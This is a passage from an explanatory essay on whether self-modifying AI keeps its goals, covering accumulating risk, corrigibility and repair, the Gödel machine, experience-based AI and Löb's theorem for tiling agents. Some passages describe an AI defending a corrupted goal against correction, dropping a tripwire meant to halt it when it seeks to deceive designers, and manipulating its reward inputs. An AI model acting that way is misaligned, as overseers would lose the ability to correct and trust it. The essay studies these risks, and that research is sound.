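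### Fewer and larger changes

An AI might never make a billion changes. If it does not know how to modify itself safely, it has a reason to avoid doing so often. It could make only a handful of changes, each time designing an entirely new architecture and transferring its values to it. For ten changes, a 99 percent chance of survival requires a risk of about 0.1 percent per change. About 3,000 flawless trials would support that figure, compared with 300 billion for an AI that makes a billion changes.

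But such changes are hard to test, since nobody will have 3,000 similar architectures to try. A new architecture is also likely to bring a new model of the world, in which the old specification may lose its clear meaning, as with de Blanc's corridor. The risk could easily be much higher than 0.1 percent. At 5 percent per change, the goals would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten changes.

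Another way to reduce n is to count only the changes that matter. *Tiling Agents* recommends something like mathematical proof only for certain types of self-modification, during certain stages of the AI's development. The main example is a change to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals. If one change in a thousand is of this type, a billion changes include only a million dangerous ones, and a risk of 10⁻⁸ for each gives a 99 percent chance of survival. The AI would then need a reliable way to recognise dangerous changes, even when they look like harmless improvements in speed, as the faulty search in the customer program did.

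The number of changes could also be small because AIs decline to improve themselves. Most accounts of catastrophe assume they would improve themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. One reason to take the idea seriously is that the risk accumulates with each change. An AI that cares about its present goals gains little from a more capable successor that will probably pursue different ones, so it might wait until it has a better method of preserving its goals. That would not protect anyone from an AI that underestimates the risk, or from developers who make the changes themselves.

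### Repairing the damage

The argument also assumes that damage is permanent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has claimed that corrigible systems will correct towards the intended goal. If he is right, an AI that started with slightly wrong goals, or acquired them through a bad change, could help its designers fix them, and errors would tend to shrink over time instead of accumulating.

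How much repair helps depends on whether any of the damage is permanent. Suppose the probability p that a change corrupts the goals is 10⁻⁶, and that designers repair 99.9 percent of corrupted goals while the rest are lost for good. The risk of permanent damage is then 10⁻⁹ per change. Repair raises the chance that the goals survive a million changes from 37 percent to 99.9 percent, but it only postpones the problem, because the chance that they survive a billion changes is still 37 percent.

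The result is different if every corruption remains repairable. Suppose that after each later change, someone has a 10 percent chance of noticing and repairing the damage. A corruption then lasts about ten changes on average, and over the long run the AI has the wrong goals about one hundred-thousandth of the time. That fraction does not grow with the number of changes. Even a short lapse could be disastrous in a powerful AI, but a large n alone no longer makes disaster inevitable.

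Damage to corrigibility, the AI's willingness to accept correction, is the most likely to be permanent. Designers can still fix a wrong goal if the AI remains corrigible, but otherwise the AI will defend that goal, as a realistic agent does in the model of Everitt and colleagues. This suggests a compromise in which the AI proves that its changes preserve corrigibility and relies on tests and repair for everything else. Corrigibility would then need a formal definition, which may be no easier to write than a definition of harm.

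Yudkowsky accepted detecting problems only as a fallback. In his replies under Sotala's post, he said that finding a problem is useful because the designers may learn early enough to abandon an unsafe approach. He called it suicidal to correct the problem, declare the AI back on track and continue. The fix removes only the fault that the designers found, and the method that produced that fault may have produced others.

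Yudkowsky also explained why it is hard to build detection into the AI. Programmers could add a tripwire that halts the AI whenever it begins to look for ways to deceive them. But a self-modifying AI will keep the tripwire only if its goals lead it to prefer being halted and examined over continuing. He regarded designing such goals as a hard open problem.

An outside institution might detect a bad change instead. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will make it feasible to preserve highly nuanced specifications of values and to create long-lived institutions that pursue a wide variety of goals. An institution that held its own record of the intended values could compare the AI with that record, without relying on the AI's own goals, which a bad change may have damaged. It would have to notice the damage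 before the AI became able to resist repair.

### The "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI called OpenCog, rejected the demand for proof altogether. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) responded to commenters who hoped his project would fail because they thought an AI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone. By the "Scary Idea" Goertzel meant the claim that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause human extinction.

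He said he had never seen a clear argument for the claim, so he assembled one from four beliefs that he found among its supporters:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon diverge from them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
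- Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, rapid self-improvement is highly likely to produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found only the first of these beliefs reasonably plausible. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He expected a gradual path to human-level AI, with no intelligence explosion before then. As for the last belief, he did not think anyone could yet estimate the probability.

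His list omits the argument from repeated risk, although that argument is probably the best support for the fourth belief. His view of human values weakens it somewhat, because if an AI can depart a little from human values without disaster, p should include only the changes that cause serious harm. But p would have to be far smaller for a billion changes to be safe.

Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was possible. He thought "safety" was difficult to turn into a precise goal and that the proofs would require far too much computation. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, which he considered a possible path to a provably safe AGI but much too wasteful to build. Citing neuroscience and his own design work, he strongly suspected that any general intelligence with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

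A proof about the criterion behind a system's behaviour may still be possible when the behaviour is unpredictable, as Deep Blue suggests. Goertzel's objection is more serious if the part of the system that holds the goals and accepts changes is also unpredictable. OpenCog was meant to get its intelligence from many interacting processes, and such a system may have no separate part for a proof to cover.

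Goertzel wanted developers to learn by experiment, building early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. They would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause development, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This differs from testing every change because most of the learning would happen before rapid self-improvement begins.

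Experiments on an early system can mislead because it may behave well for reasons that later stop applying. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives the example of an AI that learns to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what people ask, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. More experiments with the weak version would not reveal the problem, so Goertzel's theory would have to predict it. That is a difficult requirement for a theory based on toddlers and robot maids, though perhaps no harder than the one Yudkowsky set for his own theory.

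### When the proof is wrong

A proof can be mistaken too. Sotala and his co-author warned that the Singularity Institute's eventual proof of Friendliness "may simply be wrong". They noted that Yudkowsky himself wanted people to treat mathematical claims as uncertain, like any other belief. They also expected the finished AI to contain shortcuts and compromises absent from the theory, in which case the proof would describe a different system from the one running.

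In the comments, a research assistant in cryptography recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it for a thesis. A machine checker would probably have caught the mistake, whereas human reviewers often have to trust the author on details. But machine checking would not remove doubts about the specification, the axioms and the checker itself, which also applied to the sorting proof.

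These remaining doubts all count toward ε, which could be uncomfortably large. If ε is 10 percent, the AI has a 90 percent chance of keeping its goals. That is a poor chance when everyone's life may depend on it, but it is still much better than the 37 percent that a very good set of tests gives after a million changes. Designers can also spend years examining one checker and one set of axioms, which they could never do for each of a million changes.

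The chance of survival stays at 1 − ε only while the AI keeps the same axioms, checker and specification. An AI that moves to new hardware or learns new physics needs new axioms, any of which may be false. If it adds a hundred, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are true is about 90 percent. The risk grows with the number of new axioms, so it remains small only if the AI can make most of its improvements without adding any.

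## Rewriting only on proof: the Gödel machine

An AI that relies on proofs about its own changes has to reason about its own code, including the code that finds and checks proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can reason about its own code in this way and may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

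A rewrite counts as useful if it raises the machine's expected utility over the rest of its lifetime. Such a rewrite often leaves the machine's goals intact, but it does not have to.

### How the machine works

A programmer supplies the initial software, which has two main parts that run side by side. The solver does the machine's ordinary work, such as steering a robot, and can be any program, however poor. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself.

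The software also contains axioms, which describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the cost of each instruction, and the inputs that count as rewards
- whatever the programmer knows about how the environment responds to the machine
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation
- the contents of memory at the start, including the initial software
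- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself without storing an endless series of copies inside copies, because it can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The searcher tries "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to save space. It can also read part of the memory and record it as a theorem, which lets the machine use what it has observed. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so the proofs need hardly any checking. The technique also writes a program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.

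Short techniques get most of the searcher's time. In phase i of the search, each technique w may run for 2^i × P(w) steps, where P(w) is a probability that shrinks as w gets longer. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running the right technique from the start, but the constant can be enormous. If P(w) halves with every extra bit, a 100-bit technique (about a dozen characters of text) that needs 1,000 steps may not get them until the search has used about 10^33 steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take some 4 × 10^16 years. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it must first find the proof for that rewrite. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a programmer should supply as extra axioms to make the search practical.

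### The condition for a rewrite

The machine runs switchprog only when the searcher has proved a theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t₁)]

- t₁ is a moment in the near future. Checking a proof takes time, so the theorem must concern a moment that has not yet passed.
- s(t₁) is the state of the machine at t₁, including all its software, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment.
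- switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at t₁, the machine runs switchprog. If it is 0, the machine carries on as before and keeps searching.
- ⊕ means "with this change", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1) is the machine's state with the bit set to 1.
- u is the utility function, which gives the value of being in a certain state.

A typical utility function is the expected sum of all future rewards:

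u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward the machine receives at step t, T is the last step of its lifetime, and E_μ is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by the probability distribution μ. The axioms need not specify μ exactly, as long as they state which distributions are possible.

The condition means that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Once the searcher has proved this, a small routine checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ and hands control to switchprog. Nothing else can set the bit. Schmidhuber also allows a looser version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine makes any change it can prove is at least as good as continuing to search.

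### An example with a slow search

Suppose the solver is the customer program, which looks up names by reading an alphabetical list of a million names from the top. A request arrives every 1,000 steps, and each name is equally likely. The machine receives a reward of 1 if it answers correctly before the next request arrives, and 0 otherwise. If a comparison takes one step, this search can reach at most 1,000 names in time, so its average reward is at most 0.001 per request. The machine has a million requests left in its lifetime.

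The searcher comes up with a switchprog that installs binary search in 200 steps and then deletes the proof searcher. Let t₁ be the moment when the next request arrives. To meet the condition, the machine can prove that:

1. The list is in alphabetical order at t₁, and no part of the program changes it afterwards.
2. On such a list, binary search finds any name in at most 20 comparisons.
3. Installing it leaves the rest of the solver working, so the machine answers every request in time, including the first.
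4. If the machine does not switch, it has at most a 0.001 chance of answering the first request, because approving any other rewrite takes at least 1,000 steps.
5. No program can earn more than 1 per request.

Switching is therefore worth 1,000,000. Carrying on is worth at most 0.001 for the first request and 999,999 for the others, or 999,999.001 in total. Switching is worth more, so the machine switches.

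Statement 5 limits the reward any later rewrite could bring, so the machine never has to work out what it would find by searching longer. Most tasks have no limit that is so easy to prove and so close to what the machine can achieve. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which option is better, not the exact value of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

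This is harder than it looks because the machine would keep its proof searcher. In the customer example, switchprog deletes the searcher, so no later rewrite can spoil the gain. A machine that keeps its searcher has to show that future rewrites will not do harm. That seems to require relying on its own future proofs, which runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a formal system can prove its own soundness.

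### What "globally optimal" means

A program that improves itself in small steps can get stuck by taking a modest gain now and missing a larger one later. Schmidhuber proves that a Gödel machine avoids this, and he calls its rewrites globally optimal. In his proof, a machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes every better rewrite it would find later. If waiting were worth more, switching would not satisfy the condition for a rewrite.

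"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would produce if it kept searching. A much better redesign that the searcher would take a trillion years to find hardly counts, since the machine would no longer be running by then. The comparison also uses the machine's own utility function, so the rewrite may be terrible by other standards.

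The theorem also needs the axioms to be true. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the programmer includes an axiom that the customer list is always sorted, but another computer adds new names at the bottom. The machine could then prove that binary search always works, install it and fail to find some customers who are on the list.

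The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves any. Its acceptance rule is therefore incomplete. He replies that people cannot do much about unprovable improvements either, but engineers often adopt improvements they have tested but not proved, and many of these work.

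### Does the machine keep its goals?

The machine judges every rewrite by its present utility function. Schmidhuber argued that it could not install a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present one. This makes the machine what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent.

The text of the goal has no such protection. Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace its utility function if it can prove that doing so yields more utility under the old one. He also describes environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Its behaviour would still serve the original goal, but it would have no way to check later changes.

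Properties that the utility function leaves out are not protected either. Suppose that new customers do go at the bottom of the list, so that binary search misses 1 percent of names and reports that those customers do not exist. The old search usually answered too late, but it never reported that a listed customer did not exist. The utility function scores a false answer the same as a late one, so binary search earns 0.99 per request and the old search at most 0.001. If the machine can prove that it will not find anything better in time, it switches to binary search. If the utility function subtracted 1,000 for each false answer, binary search would earn 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 per request, and the machine would reject it.

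Maximizing expected utility also allows risks to an AI's goals to add up over many changes. A rewrite might have a 99 percent chance of doubling the machine's future reward and a 1 percent chance of corrupting its goals, so that it earns nothing. The rewrite would multiply the reward by 1.98 on average, and a Gödel machine that could prove this would accept it. After 100 such rewrites, the machine's goals would have only a 37 percent chance of being intact, even if every proof was correct. Yudkowsky feared that risks would add up in this way with testing. Schmidhuber lets the programmer choose a utility function that considers the worst case instead of the average, which would rule out such gambles but might also rule out most useful changes in an uncertain world.

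A proof that a rewrite increases expected utility is in effect a proof that it preserves the machine's goals, provided that the axioms are true and the utility function expresses everything the designers care about, including how much risk they would accept. Schmidhuber's typical utility function doesn't meet the second condition, because it adds up reward inputs, which the machine might manipulate.

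### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into a working program. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), he and Schmidhuber wrote that they knew of no earlier full implementation, and described their own as an "ongoing effort". They found the 2003 specification awkward to program. It did not make clear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the remaining lifetime, and its condition for a rewrite mentioned only the bit that activates switchprog, not switchprog itself.

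Their solution uses continuations, which are explicit descriptions of what a program will do next. The new condition compares two of them:

u(s, wait until t and run switchprog) > u(s, carry on as before)

Here s is the state the machine expects to be in shortly before t. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber stress that u must come from the machine as it is now. If u came from the state under evaluation, the machine could rewrite its utility function arbitrarily. It would then be the hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues, which changes its goal to one that is easier to satisfy.

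They proposed two ways to look for a proof. The machine could generate theorems from the axioms until one had the right form. Or it could start with a promising switchprog, such as an optimisation that compilers already use, and run both continuations on a copy of its own state until it settled the inequality or ran out of time.

They considered it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing program. Until the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. This is true of the processing time, but it leaves out the work of writing the axioms. They did warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would tend towards a "poor" program.

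By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a special language in which code can inspect and change itself. Their second paper, published in 2012, was still about working towards an actual Gödel machine. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink now had a system called Sleight, which lets a running process examine and modify itself or other processes at about 50 million moments per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

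Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. He was still working on the axioms, which meant writing a description of how Sleight runs programs into a program that Sleight was itself running. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope, since they usually reason about things that don't change during the proof. A Gödel machine has to prove theorems about its own running code, including the prover. Neither the 2011 paper nor Muehlhauser's interview reports a machine that proved a rewrite useful and then carried it out.

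### From proof to growth

Steunebrink already doubted in 2013 that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for superintelligence. He thought developers might have to raise an AI more like a child, with regular tests and corrections. He was working on both approaches in case one failed.

Three years later, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, argued against relying on proof. Schmidhuber was now a co-author of a case against depending on the method he had invented. They gave three reasons:

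- A proof holds only under its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always idealised and incomplete. When the system meets something its designers did not foresee, the proof is worthless.
- Because of Löb's theorem, a system that rewrites itself on proof progressively loses trust in its successors, although researchers were looking for ways around this.
- Finding useful rewrites by searching for proofs requires either very powerful axioms, which demand great foresight from the designers, or a search that is probably too expensive to carry out.

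The third reason is the most damaging to the Gödel machine as a practical design, as the search times suggest. "Worthless" is too strong a word in the first reason, because a proof that binary search works on a sorted list remains useful in a complicated world, provided that somebody checks that the list is sorted. A footnote in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* raises the further worry that a system might perfectly optimise itself for a flawed utility function.

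Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed "experience-based AI" instead. The system's knowledge consists of small pieces called granules, which predict what will happen and suggest what to do. It modifies itself by adding and deleting them. A new granule starts with very low confidence, so at first it only makes predictions. If these come true, it begins to influence the system's actions. Otherwise, the system eventually deletes it. The people in charge can revise the system's requirements at any time, and the system cannot modify the part that turns requirements into subgoals. They must also test the system regularly while it grows, before it becomes too powerful or able to deceive them.

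Small, reversible changes are a reasonable answer to the argument from repeated risk, which assumes that nothing repairs the damage. But the authors claim that such changes are safe without proof, and their reasons support only a weaker claim. Confidence in a granule rises when its predictions are accurate, but an AI can also predict the results of a harmful action very accurately. The authors partly acknowledge this by distinguishing changes that do not damage the system's knowledge from changes that do not lead to forbidden acts. They rely on tests for the second kind, but had only begun to develop a theory of testing. They also assume that the world is not too deceptive, especially early on.

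*AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $196,650 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for the proposal. An existing system, AERA, served as the proof of concept. Steunebrink still saw a role for formal reasoning. His 2016 paper allows that designers might formally verify parts of an experience-based AI. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outlined Holon, which is not a Gödel machine but is meant to reason about whether a desired property survives when parts are combined into a larger whole. They considered this ability important for safety.

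The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known later system to share the name, rewrites its own code and evaluates the results with tests instead of searching for proofs.

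## Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

Suppose the customer program is about to install a successor that keeps its proof searcher and will continue looking for faster search routines. The successor will follow the same acceptance rule the program uses now, installing a routine only after finding a proof that the routine finds every name on the list. Yet the program cannot prove in general that the routines its successor installs will be correct, even though both use the same axioms and proof checker.

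After two MIRI workshops with Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out this difficulty in a paper, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced in 2013. The paper is about tiling agents, so called because each generation approves another like itself, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with this research, defines tiling more generally as a set of properties that no self-modification will change when predecessor and successor both have them.

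### Approving a successor without predicting it

If the program worked out in advance which routines its successor would install and checked each of them, the successor's search would be pointless, because the program would already have done the work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its particular actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot predict in detail what a mind smarter than theirs will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists "Vingean reflection" as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents.

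Chess shows why the principle is reasonable. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger program could play as well as it does. But a weaker player can still inspect the program and see that it is trying to win, as in MIRI's Deep Blue example. Under the principle, an agent may similarly prove something about all its successor's actions at once, such as that the successor's motors move only when its checker has confirmed a proof. The agent may not simulate the successor to find out what it will do.

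Textbook models of rational choice avoid this problem by placing the agent outside its environment, where it never has to reason about itself (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A program that rewrites itself does face the problem, because it is part of what it reasons about.

### The missing step

Let T be the theory, meaning the axioms and rules of inference, in which the agent writes its proofs, and let G be its goal. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, an action "serves G" if it either achieves G or changes nothing of importance. For the customer program, an action is the installation of a routine, and it serves G if the routine finds every name. The symbol □φ means "T contains a proof of the statement φ". The argument then runs as follows:

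1. The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action serves G.
2. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.
3. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove that, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b serves G).
4. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that, for every b, if the successor takes b, then b serves G.
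5. To get from line 3 to line 4, the agent needs □(b serves G) → (b serves G), for every b.

According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust between such agents means a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true. Line 5 would supply that proof, but T cannot prove the line in general, even though anyone who believes T's axioms will agree that what T proves is true.

A routine that answers "not found" to every request is useless, and the agent can easily prove that it does not serve G. The agent also wants to prove that its successor will never install this routine. Since the successor installs whatever T proves correct, the agent has to show that T does not prove the routine correct. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so showing that T does not prove a particular statement amounts to showing that T is consistent. Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind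 can prove its own consistency. So although the agent knows that the routine is useless, it cannot rule out in this way that its successor will install it.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every statement, including the true ones. For any theory T that includes basic arithmetic, and any statement φ:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it proves anyway. The logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner with this limitation "modest", as Ahrenbach (2024) notes in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The theorem can also be written inside T as □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

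The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that it has a proof of it.
- If T has proofs of "φ implies ψ" and of φ, it has a proof of ψ, and T can prove this.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, because any proof can be checked line by line, and T can describe the checking.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then φ". Gödel's method of turning sentences into numbers makes such sentences possible in ordinary arithmetic. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

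1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L states.
8. □L, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would therefore prove every φ, including "0 = 1". By the theorem, T proves line 5 of the argument for an action b only if T already proves that b serves G. The agent would have to prove beforehand that every action its successor might take serves G.

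Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty by itself. A real computer reads only proofs of limited length, and for any fixed length, T can check all the shorter proofs and confirm that none ends in a falsehood. But a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of bounded length, as Andrew Critch proved in 2016.

### Three generations

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁. Each theory includes such axioms only about theories below it, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

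| Agent | Theory it uses | Theories it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | Only theories weaker than T₀ |

The first agent sees that its successor acts only on proofs in T₁. The first agent's axioms state that such proofs are correct, so it can supply the missing step and builds the second agent. The second builds the third in the same way. The third has no axiom stating that proofs in T₀ are correct, so it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

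An AI that expected to make a billion changes could begin at level one billion. It could even begin with a theory that justifies trust in every numbered level, but its first successor would have to use a particular numbered level, with only finitely many below it. Logicians can define endlessly many levels above that theory, but starting at one of them doesn't help, because every descending sequence of levels stops after finitely many steps.

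Each agent can also prove less than the one before it, so the system gets worse at recognising improvements as it modifies itself. In a game called the hydra, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. Every way of playing eventually kills every hydra. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but it cannot prove the general statement covering all heights. T₁ can, because it can show that T₀ has a proof for each height, and its extra axioms let it conclude that what T₀ proves is true. If the correctness of a new routine depended on the general statement, the second agent could install the routine but the third could not.

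### Keeping the strength of the theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite tower of theories in which each theory Tₙ proves that whatever the next one, Tₙ₊₁, proves is true. The simplest version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so adding 1 to every index in a proof in T₀ turns it into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that whatever T₀ itself proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every statement, including false ones.

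Their repair attaches a condition to each axiom:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

Here ψ(n) means that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) is true for every n, and a program can confirm any single case by calculation. Each agent can therefore trust the next. But none of the theories can prove that ψ holds for every n, so the trick with the indices no longer works.

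The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement, that some n encodes a contradiction in ZF. It does so because it can prove that it would be inconsistent if ψ held for every n. Suppose an AI that uses T₀ runs a program that searches for such a contradiction and stops when it finds one. The AI could prove that the program will stop, so it might wait forever for that to happen.

A second construction in the paper, due to Benya Fallenstein and known as parametric polymorphism, does better. It adds to the theory a whole number k whose value the axioms leave open, and an axiom of this form:

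k > 0 → (□φ → φ with k − 1 in place of k)

If a successor proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, the predecessor can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, as long as k is above zero. Building the successor takes one step, which brings the total to k, so the predecessor can approve the successor. The successor uses the same theory, so it can repeat the argument for its own successor. The axioms hold whatever number k stands for, so the theory is consistent and proves nothing false about ordinary arithmetic.

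The designers can think of k as large as they like, but the agent cannot prove even that k is above zero, and all its trust depends on that. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present this as a realistic set of beliefs, since it is unclear what k would mean to an agent that used it.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought these ideas closer to working software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They implemented the step from "φ has a proof" to φ by assuming that there is an infinite set large enough to build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. With an endless hierarchy of such assumptions, they could support a relative of parametric polymorphism intended for systems that replace themselves. However, the extra assumptions go beyond ordinary set theory, and if one of them were false, every proof that used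 it would be unreliable.

### Changing the logic

Nik Weaver took a different approach in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, also from 2013. He added a notion of "assertible" to Peano arithmetic, whose rules for this notion do not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. Such a system can in effect verify its own soundness by showing that whatever it proves is assertible. Weaver used this to license agents to act.

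The approach works if an agent needs only assertibility. But a customer wants the search routine to find the name, and inferring "the routine works" from "it is assertible that the routine works" has the same form as line 5. Löb's proof doesn't use the assumption that Weaver dropped, so a system that made this inference for every statement would prove everything.

Löb's proof applies to any notion that obeys the same conditions as provability, and Ahrenbach applies it to knowledge and belief. KD45, the standard logic of belief, assumes positive introspection, meaning that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. KD45 also assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can form self-referential sentences, then by Löb's theorem, it believes a contradiction. S4 and S5, the standard logics of knowledge, fail in a similar way.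 His remedy is to drop positive introspection. An agent may then hold a belief if, as far as it can tell, the belief might amount to knowledge, but it need not believe that all its beliefs do.

Dropping positive introspection may suit a cautious human reasoner better than a machine that relies on proofs, since the machine can always check a proof it has found and so establish that the proof exists. A more serious problem is that dropping it cannot make Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge safe for agents that can form a sentence S meaning "the agent does not know S", and he insists that any advanced agent could form such sentences. The logic keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. If the agent knew S, S would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know S. That is what S states, so S is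 a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction, a version of one that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, does not depend on positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logic of belief avoids it by not assuming that beliefs are true, but for the same reason gives an agent no way to infer that a successor's beliefs are true.

### Proving that a proof will exist

The simplest of the recent results keeps the logic unchanged and changes what the agent has to prove. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, considers programs that are asked whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept a given program as their successor. The aim is to write a program that accepts the chocolate and approves a wide range of successors, without any chain of successors leading to one that refuses the chocolate.

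A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and approves only good successors. Payor's first program accepts the chocolate and approves a successor Y when it finds a proof in T that Y is good. If T proves only true statements, this program is good. But it will not approve a copy of itself, because it would first have to prove that, for every Y, if T proves Y is good, then Y is good. When Y is a program that refuses the chocolate, proving this again amounts to proving that T is consistent.

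Payor then changes the definition. A program is good in the new sense if

- it accepts the chocolate, and
- for every successor that it approves, T contains a proof that the successor is good in the new sense.

The revised program approves Y when it finds a proof that Y is good in the new sense. To approve a copy of itself, it has to show that if T contains such a proof, then T contains such a proof. This is trivially true, so the program tiles. It also approves every successor that the first program would have approved.

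The revised program only has to conclude that its successor will have a proof, not that its successor will be right. Its designers, who reason from outside the program, can draw that second conclusion if they believe that T proves only true statements. They can repeat this along any chain of successors, concluding each time that the next will accept the chocolate too.

Because Payor's definition joins its conditions with "and", every program in the chain must accept the chocolate, whatever T proves about its successors. A similar definition with "or" would be much worse. Suppose an agent may take an action if the action is safe or if T proves that the agent may take it. A proof of permission is then enough for permission, so Löb's theorem guarantees such a proof for every action, however harmful.

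Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a commenter who proposed it 13 years earlier. The revised program still rejects a harmless successor that searches for a proof that a proof exists, because approving it would require getting from a proof that a proof exists to the proof itself. Payor suspects that the original problem comes from using one proof of fixed length to certify later proofs of any length, but says he cannot fully explain why Löb's theorem stops working when the lengths can grow. One reader objected that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that agents with different ones would distrust each other, but withdrew the objection after realising that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

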